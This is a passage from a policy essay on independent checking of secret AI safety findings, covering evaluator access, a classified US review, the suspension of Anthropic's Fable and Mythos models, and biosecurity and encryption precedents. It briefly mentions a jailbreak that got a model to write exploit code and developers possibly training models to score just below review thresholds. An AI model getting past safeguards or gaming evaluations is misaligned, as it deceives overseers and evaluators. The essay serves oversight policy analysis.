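Those promises have often been vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, which makes it hard to tell when they have broken their word. The scores measure written commitments, so a company's actual practice may be better or worse than its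 score. A framework that matched the best company on each criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards can't fully explain the low scores.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Faster reports will help after something goes wrong, but they won't give officials biological test results before a model is released.

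Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor might read evidence that the public can't. How much this helps with biology will depend on whether the auditor sees the transcripts and employs someone who can judge them. An annual audit could also come after several new models have gone on sale.

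### What evaluators need and developers fear

Access can mean anything from a chat window to the inside of the model. Charnock and colleagues divided it into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send prompts and read answers, possibly with safeguards switched off | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| 2 | Also retrain it on the evaluator's data and see some internal signals | Substantial, including test methods and sample sizes | A large rise in capability |
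| 3 | Full view of its internal workings and safety classifiers | Comprehensive, including internal test reports and transcripts | A step change, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The extra access can change an evaluator's conclusion. If a model scores low on a biology test but much higher after the evaluator retrains it on relevant examples, it probably already had the capability. Internal transcripts would also let the evaluator check whether the developer's testers had missed it.

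AI evaluators often see much less evidence than FDA reviewers do. Charnock and colleagues describe a case in which the evaluator METR received only OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That assurance is better than none, but an FDA reviewer would ask for the results themselves.

Evaluators also have little time. Under the EU code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and the private evaluator Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio had 22 days with GPT-6.2 Astra, of which only about 16 were weekdays. With less than about three weeks, evaluators can usually run existing tests but not design new ones or repeat those that fail. With longer access, though, the developer may change the model before the evaluation ends.

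The EU code also requires "appropriate" access to the model but doesn't define that access precisely. Charnock and colleagues think the first level already meets the code's "best practice" standard. A developer might therefore comply while showing an outside evaluator little more than the model's answers.

Developers have reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access. Full transcripts may contain details about specific pathogens, and an evaluator who works for several companies could accidentally carry one company's methods to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time and may delay a release. Charnock and colleagues judged that developers could probably manage these problems by removing sensitive details that aren't central to the result, or by limiting the riskiest reports to evaluators with strong security.

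### Executive Order 14409

The US government has built a more secretive review of AI models under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 (full text in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order's benchmarks concern cyber capabilities, such as finding flaws in software, and it does not mention biology. It is still a useful example of a government keeping its review of AI models classified.

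Under the order, officials develop classified benchmarks and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorise a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review could miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part, officials define the covered models too narrowly, or 30 days is too short.

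The administration finished the detailed framework in August, but an official gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported that open-source developers were largely left out and that a left-right coalition wanted the document published.

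The White House had not released the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 almost entirely redacted pages, which Marcus (2026) described in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On October 9 the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, still described the process as internal to government. It is unclear whether the White House has published the framework since.

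The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. It proposes having federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory do the assessments, since they have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

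The objection is sound, although the FDA also writes the standards it applies. But the FDA publishes its guidance, so a statistician outside the agency can say that a standard is too low or that the agency ignored it. Nobody without access can do that with a classified threshold. The proposed assessors would be an improvement, but several work closely with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of AI companies than of the government.

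### The restriction of Fable

The government took its most forceful action against an AI model ten days after the order, using a different legal power. On June 9 Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On June 12 the Commerce Department told the company to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

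Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) noted that officials had published neither the order nor the reason for it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter. Such letters are normally private because the department mostly uses them to tell one exporter that a particular sale needs a licence, but this one affected everyone using the models.

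Most of the public explanation therefore came from the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that some observers suspected political punishment, since the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March after a dispute over military contracts. Others thought the company had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Without the government's reasons, readers had no good way to choose between these explanations.

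Anthropic gave a fuller account on June 30. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said weaker models could do the same. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding. It also said CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

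*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions that day after reviewing the national security concerns. Fable returned on July 1, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement as a "fragile truce". Anthropic's account may be entirely accurate, but Anthropic had the most to gain from it, and the public was relying on the company even for CAISI's opinion.

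Even when the FDA keeps a rejection letter from the public, the drug company has the written reasons and can answer them with new data. Anthropic says it had to infer the government's complaint from conversations and a report it believed had led to the order.

The legal basis was also uncertain. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited a power to control emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military intelligence. The law firm considered it unprecedented to base a worldwide licence requirement for every foreign person on these grounds. A customer with employees in Canada went to court, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

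### Is informal review worse than an "FDA for AI"?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes drug-style approval for AI because it expects political interference and regulation that favours established companies. Even so, it points out that a formal system created by Congress would have to give technical reasons, allow appeals and answer to lawmakers. Cato wrote that after the Fable episode, nobody knew what had made the model too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough, and it called the result a licensing system in disguise.

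Cato is persuasive about procedure. A company can't correct a safety problem if it doesn't know what the regulator found, and a court can't easily review a decision made in private conversations. Cato's claim that companies will face retaliation if they refuse voluntary tests is weaker. Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards before launch, so the government was not punishing it for refusing. The administration also had not finished the voluntary framework. The episode mainly shows that a voluntary review gives a developer little protection if officials later use another power.

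The government has published little defence of its secrecy, so the case for it has to come mostly from the executive order. The order is meant to protect American technology from theft, and it allows for confidentiality and nondisclosure terms when developers share unreleased models. A company would be foolish to hand over its best model without such terms. Publishing the benchmarks could also show hostile governments which abilities worry American officials, and could let developers train their models to score just below the threshold.

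These are good reasons to classify test questions, and perhaps thresholds, but much weaker reasons to hide an unclassified document that presumably explains how the review works. A smaller developer could learn how to submit a model and how long the process takes without learning anything about how to attack a power grid. The same would be true of the rules and deadlines for a biological review.

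### Why dangerous findings have few second readers

Drug companies routinely send largely the same evidence to regulators in several countries, and those regulators sometimes disagree. In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's treatment, against the advice of its outside advisers. That December the European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended refusing it. A patient who had never seen the trial data could learn from the disagreement that the evidence was contested.

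A second review is valuable because reviewers make different mistakes. If three reviewers work independently and each has a 30% chance of missing a serious error, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or about 3%. Real reviewers share some training and assumptions, so the true figure would be higher, but probably still well below 30%.

Each added review team could also leak the file. If each of the three teams has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 3%. A drug company might accept that risk. But if the file contains prompts that help people make a weapon, an official might reasonably prefer one team, even though it would be much more likely to miss the error.

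Classification further limits who can review the evidence. A reader normally needs a security clearance and a reason to see the particular file, and the United States generally gives clearances only to its own citizens. Many virologists who could judge the evidence are foreign or have never needed a clearance. Some who have one may work for the agency whose verdict needs checking. An outside evaluator could spend months getting clearances for its staff, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

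The Fable order suggests that national limits fit AI development badly. It restricted access to models, not classified test results, but it shut out foreign employees of the company that built the models. On June 26 the Commerce Department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos, along with certain trusted partners and their foreign employees. Read literally, the original restriction would also have covered British government testers at AISI, which had helped test Fable's safeguards weeks earlier.

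That earlier testing shows that parallel review of AI models is possible when the material isn't classified. American and British officials, private evaluators and Anthropic's staff all tried to get past the same safeguards before the launch. If the United States classified its biological benchmarks, as it has done with its cyber benchmarks, British testers could still run their own tests. But they could check the American conclusion only if the US government agreed to share its evidence. Even then, the terms of sharing might stop them from telling the public they disagreed.

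## How have dangerous findings been checked without publication?

In December 2026, the United States shared one of its secret findings about AI with British officials through classified channels, and one of the officials then told reporters that it was valid. The finding concerned encryption, but biologists had faced the same problem of checking a result without publishing the dangerous part.

| Case | What the public did not get | Who could check it | Error found? | Time taken |
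|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 bird flu papers, 2011–12 | Experimental details, until full publication | Journal referees and a US advisory board | None in the main results, but the public had the wrong idea of how deadly the virus was | Nine or ten months from submission to full publication |
| Botulinum "type H", 2013 | The toxin's gene sequence | Laboratories that received the bacterium | Yes, because existing antitoxin worked | About 20 months |
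| AI-designed proteins, 2025 | Some data and code | Applicants whom a committee approves | None announced | Access still restricted |
| Weaknesses in encryption, 2026 | Methods, dates and the names of the algorithms | The companies and at least two governments | None announced | Britain confirmed the finding a day after the first public warning |

### The bird flu papers

In August 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted papers about H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Each team had made a laboratory virus, based wholly or partly on H5N1, that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

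The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, whether the journals should print the papers. In December the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. It wanted the government to give those details to scientists and health officials with a legitimate need.

The government had no system for sharing the details only with approved recipients. Officials would have had to decide which people in which countries qualified, and how to stop them from passing the details on. Export controls and freedom-of-information law made this harder. At a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012, 22 experts and officials concluded that nobody could build such a system quickly enough. They preferred that both papers be published in full after a delay.

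At the end of March the advisory board read revised manuscripts and changed its mind. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

Press reports had described Fouchier's virus as both airborne and deadly, and while the papers were unavailable, outsiders had no data to check the reports against. Fouchier eventually explained in public that none of the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had died. A short summary with the number of deaths could have prevented the misunderstanding without helping anyone make the virus.

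The board was asked only whether publication was safe, and its members did not repeat the experiments. The best evidence for the results was that two teams had reached similar conclusions by different routes. An AI developer could easily blur the difference between judging whether a finding is safe to publish and checking whether it is correct. It could announce that outside experts had reviewed a secret finding when they had only agreed that it should stay secret.

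A developer with a dangerous finding today couldn't simply take it to the same board. Snyder and colleagues, cited in the *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, argue that the board was meant to give technical help with difficult experiments, but that the government has rarely consulted it and the board stopped offering such help after the H5N1 dispute. The American review process also covers only federally funded research, which excludes most of what AI companies do.

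### The toxin called type H

In October 2013, researchers at California's public health department reported that bacteria from a baby with botulism made an apparently new toxin. Botulinum toxins cause paralysis, and doctors treat patients with antitoxin, which contains antibodies that neutralise toxin still in the blood. Scientists sort the toxins into types by which antibodies neutralise them, and had already named types A to G.

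The Californian researchers called the new toxin type H because the available antibodies seemed not to work against it. *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* reports that they tried the standard mouse test and a large excess of a research antitoxin. Because there seemed to be no treatment, they kept the toxin's gene sequence out of public databases, and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* agreed to publish the report without it.

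Other laboratories could check the claim once they had the bacterium. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) received the strain after the report came out (Pellett, Tepp and colleagues, 2016, *Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA*). Genetic analysis showed that the toxin was a hybrid, with parts resembling types A and F. In June 2015 a CDC team reported that a combination of existing antibodies fully neutralised the toxins the strain produced.

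Some doubt remained because the strain also makes a type B toxin, which made tests on the mixture hard to interpret. Pellett and colleagues therefore purified the disputed toxin. In February 2016 they reported that available antitoxins neutralised it and that it was less potent in mice than the familiar A1 toxin, although it was surprisingly active in lab-grown nerve cells. Scientists now usually call it FA or HA.

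The original worry had some basis. The 2018 review *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* reports that antibodies neutralise this toxin much less efficiently than the standard toxins used for comparison. But a less efficient treatment is very different from no treatment, especially for officials deciding what to stockpile.

The researchers had withheld the sequence because antitoxin seemed useless, but that finding turned out to be wrong. Withholding the sequence made the mistake harder for others to find. The same could happen if an AI developer's scoring software wrongly recorded that a model had helped novices through a difficult laboratory step. The developer would withhold the transcripts because they looked dangerous, and outsiders could not discover that the advice in them was useless. An independent checker should therefore start with the result that led to the secrecy.

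The correction was still useful after 20 months because the toxin hadn't changed, whereas a developer might have replaced an AI model several times by then.

### IBBIS and its three tiers

By October 2025 there was a working example of the system the bird flu reviewers had lacked. That month, *Science* published a paper by Microsoft researchers and colleagues on AI-designed proteins and the software that DNA-synthesis companies use to screen orders. The researchers left some data and code out of the paper and placed them with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva.

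Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how researchers can get access to the withheld material. They give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to approve them. Approved researchers sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms. The rules provide for releasing material when the risk subsides and for handing the archive to another trusted organisation if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme indefinitely.

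Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, explained the tiers on a Microsoft Research podcast. The team had asked how much work each item would save someone who wanted to do harm. The redesigned protein sequences might save a little, and the sequences combined with the screening results might save more. The complete software went in a third tier. The team also asked whether publishing each item would change the risk, since a capable person could assemble some of the material from public tools. As a result, the published paper included a good deal of information that was missing from the December 2024 preprint.

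The rules for applicants are fairly generous. Alexanian said the team focused on what should disqualify someone, so most people with a recognisable institution and a reason for asking should be accepted. Rejected applicants receive a list of reasons and can dispute them.

Setting up this arrangement took much longer than fixing the original problem. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft said on the same podcast that the major screening systems had a patch within a week or two, but the team then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years working out what to publish and how. The journal's referees also asked for some of the sensitive details the team had withheld. Later projects should be able to move faster by reusing the arrangement. In July 2026, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues placed the data from a second study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, under the same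 arrangement.

It is harder to tell whether the scheme helps anyone find mistakes. Alexanian described it as a pilot in October 2025, and no one appears to have published since then how many people applied, how many the committee refused, or whether any reader found an error. IBBIS could publish this information every year without revealing anything dangerous.

The archive's independence is also questionable. Alexanian is an author of both papers, and Microsoft, which led the research, pays for the archive. A scientist who suspected a mistake would have to request the data from an organisation with a stake in the result. The expert committee reduces this problem, but a gatekeeper that had taken no part in the research would be safer.

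### A warning about encryption

On December 2, 2026, three American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

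Readers didn't know which companies or systems the warning involved, or whether it concerned research Anthropic had published two days earlier on a theoretical attack on the newer encryption standards. On December 3, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's research, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He would not name the algorithms, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the Americans.

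On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Without the dates, outsiders can't tell how long the companies and the government waited before warning anyone.

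Outside cryptographers could do little to check the finding. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, published before the companies' statement, Eamonn Postlethwaite of King's College London listed three plausible explanations, including a new attack on current encryption and a more efficient method for a future quantum computer. He said that no public information made any one of them more likely than the others.

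The public therefore has the word of two competing companies and two governments. That is better than one company's word, particularly since both companies found weaknesses separately, but neither has said whether they found the same ones. Whitehouse's brief public remarks also did not make clear whether British experts had tested the discovery themselves or had reviewed American work. If they only read the American analysis, they might have overlooked any mistake in it.

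### Why encryption is easier to check

Almost anyone can confirm an attack on encryption that works completely. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) discusses an earlier attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so its finders could share the code and let others watch it recover the keys.

The finder can even prove that such an attack works without sharing it. A sceptic encrypts a random 20-digit number with a fresh key and challenges the finder to read it. A finder who answers correctly almost certainly has a working method, since the chance of guessing is 1 in 100 billion billion. This test can't demonstrate a weakness that makes an attack somewhat faster but still too slow to carry out. A machine-checked proof can help in that case, but an expert still has to confirm that it proves the theorem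 that matters.

A breach of encryption can be as hard to notice as a mistaken AI safety verdict, because an eavesdropper who reads a message leaves no damage behind. Cryptographers can cope because they can attack their own systems and see whether the attack works. Biologists have no equivalent way to test how much an AI model would help with a biological attack.

Post-quantum encryption standards also existed before the warning, and the companies said the new weaknesses did not affect those standards. A bank could therefore start replacing its old encryption without knowing what was wrong with it. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own deadline for doing so from several years away to the first half of 2027. Whitehouse said about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. The new encryption won't protect messages that an adversary may have recorded years ago and could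 decrypt later.

Some biological weaknesses can be fixed quickly too, as the DNA-screening patch showed, and an AI developer can retrain a classifier. But people's vulnerability to a new virus can't be fixed quickly, because a vaccine takes months at best to develop, test and distribute. A vague public warning is also less useful in biology. A hospital would hardly know what to change if it were told that an unnamed AI model has good ideas for biological weapons.

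The likely harm also affects how much a company can publish. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described the HAWK attack and an improved attack on a reduced version of the AES cipher, because neither affected systems in use. In December, when the weaknesses did affect such systems, the company withheld its methods. An AI-biology evaluator could likewise publish full transcripts for a harmless practice task and restrict those that bear on a real weapon.

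### Giving a second team the raw evidence

The botulinum correction came from scientists who could test the bacterium themselves. For an AI-biology finding, the equivalent would be to give a second team the model, questions, transcripts and scoring code, and ask it to reach its own conclusion before seeing the first team's. A team that receives only a summary can check the arithmetic but will probably miss a faulty marking scheme.

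The second team may not need all the hazardous material. If 10% of a large set of transcripts contain the same scoring fault, a random sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one. If only 1% contain it, the chance falls to 18%, so the team would need a bigger sample or a reason to check particular transcripts. Someone other than the developer should choose the sample. The team also needs people who know both virology and AI testing to recognise the fault.

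A second team could also try newer elicitation methods, which would help when a test is becoming outdated. But the second team would need to start before the first finished. A second review of GPT-6.2 Astra that began after SecureBio's final report would have ended after the model's release.

### Who gets in, and for how long?

A larger group of vetted readers may be better than a single second team for a more exploratory check. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) proposes tiers for AI tools that could help people engineer dangerous pathogens, with criteria for judging whether users are legitimate and ways to verify their identities. NTI also sees managed access as a basis for overseeing how people use the tools.

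Evaluators could vet readers as the owners of AI tools vet users, but they would have less control afterwards. A tool's owner can record each request and close an account if its use becomes suspicious. An evaluator can't make a reader forget a dangerous prompt, and would have no record of the reader using it elsewhere. Readers of a finding therefore need stricter vetting than users of a tool with similar risks, or should be shown less of the finding.

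One access system can cover several kinds of secret. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, plans to use the same access tiers for hazardous biological information, clinical data and companies' proprietary designs. This is convenient for researchers who need all three, provided each item keeps its own reason for secrecy and its own review date.

*Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026, recommended restricting a narrow set of pathogen data that pose particular AI-related risks and having governments regularly reassess those restrictions. Under the Meselson Center's disclosure framework, researchers assess each project's hazard before submitting a proposal, again within eight weeks of starting and no later than the midpoint, and once more at the end. Their organisation then compares the last assessment with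 the earlier ones.

Reviewing withheld AI-biology findings on a fixed schedule probably isn't enough. A review should also follow whenever the developer fixes the weakness, the evaluator retires the test, or a model with public weights reaches the same level. In the botulinum case, the sensible time for a review would have been when the first good evidence appeared that antitoxin worked. The IBBIS rule of releasing material when risks subside is reasonable, but someone has to be responsible for noticing when that happens.

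Publishing the reason for a restriction has very few drawbacks. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why it refused them, and SecureBio tells readers whether its redactions affect its conclusions. A developer could similarly give a reason for each passage it withholds and name the outside expert who agreed with that reason. Readers still couldn't check the passage, but they would know whom to question if the reason later looked doubtful.

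### Computing on evidence neither side can read

An evaluator may not want to show its private questions to a developer, and the developer may not want to hand over its model. A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip, can let them run the test anyway. Both sides first agree on the software. The developer then loads an encrypted copy of the model, and the evaluator loads encrypted questions. Before either side releases its decryption key, the chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software, which both use to confirm that nobody has changed it. The enclave releases only the agreed result, such as a score.

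OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has piloted this approach with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. The partners used GPT-2, an old public model, and public questions in place of secret ones. This was a sensible way to test the procedure, but it is very different from running a developer's best unreleased model on questions about real pathogens.

Enclaves would be most useful for protecting tests. If the questions stay encrypted, the developer can't keep a record of them, so an evaluator can use them for longer and compare several models fairly. But the developer and the evaluator both have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and security researchers have found ways to extract secrets from some earlier enclaves.

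The privacy of an enclave can also hide mistakes. OpenAI's staff found the "single_true" flaw by reading transcripts, and they would have missed it if they had seen only a score. The two sides should agree in advance to let a few vetted people read a random sample of transcripts inside a secure room. The evaluator also needs proof that the model in the enclave is the one on sale, perhaps from comparing its fingerprint with the released version's.

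A different kind of joint computation could help with the shortage of misuse data. Suppose three developers detected 3, 8 and 1 serious attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and none wants to reveal its figure. Each splits its number into three random-looking parts, keeps one and sends one to each of the others.

| | Part held by developer A | Part held by developer B | Part held by developer C | Secret total |
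|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's number | 40 | −52 | 15 | 3 |
| B's number | −21 | 60 | −31 | 8 |
| C's number | 17 | 9 | −25 | 1 |
| Sum that each developer announces | 36 | 17 | −41 | 12 |

The three announced sums add up to 12, the correct total, though no developer has seen another's number. Real systems choose the parts so that each one reveals nothing by itself. Two of the developers could still work out the third's number by sharing what they know, so the method works better with more developers.

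Officials could use such totals to see whether attempts were rising across the industry, even if no company wanted to look worse than its rivals. But a person who tried all three models would be counted three times unless the companies also matched their records. The totals would also leave out attempts the companies failed to notice and those made with downloaded models.

### What each tool can repair

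| Tool | Hazardous content | Missing harm data | Ageing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second team with the raw evidence | Strong help, because experts can look for errors without publication | None | Some, if the team can try new methods before release |
| Vetted readers | Strong help, though each new reader adds some risk of a leak | Little, unless they can also see misuse records | Little if approval takes months |
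| Review dates and triggers | Some, by opening material once it is safe | None | Some, by making someone revisit an old verdict |
| Published reasons for redaction | Some, by exposing weak excuses | None | Little |
| Secure joint computing | Some, by protecting questions and models | Some, by pooling counts of attempts | Some, by keeping private questions usable for longer |

Hazardous content is the easiest of the three problems to manage. A developer that wanted outside checking could arrange a second team and a secure reading room today, and IBBIS has worked out many of the rules for admitting readers.

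Missing harm data is much harder to replace. None of these tools could reveal that a model had helped someone who was never caught, or show what that person would have managed without it. Better incident reporting would help a little. Snyder and colleagues proposed an independent authority that would collect reports without automatically punishing the people who made them. This could encourage laboratories to admit near misses, but most reports would still come from people who weren't trying to hide.

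A second team also can't prove that a harmless practice task predicts success with a dangerous one. The botulinum researchers could settle their dispute by testing the toxin and antitoxin in mice. If two teams of AI evaluators both choose a practice task that is too easy or too hard, they may agree on the wrong answer, and reading each other's transcripts won't reveal the error.

Tests go out of date, and they can be replaced only if someone keeps writing new ones. James Diggans of the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, said on the Microsoft podcast that he would like to see a study like it repeated every six months, because the AI tools it had used were already two years old. A secure archive can preserve the study's results, but a DNA company can't learn from them whether its screening will catch what the newest tools produce.

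These checks also depend on the checker receiving the right evidence. The CDC could correct the botulinum claim because it received the strain. If an AI developer doesn't disclose that some transcripts exist, a vetted reader won't know to ask for them, and an official reviewer without the power to demand the full record may not find them either.
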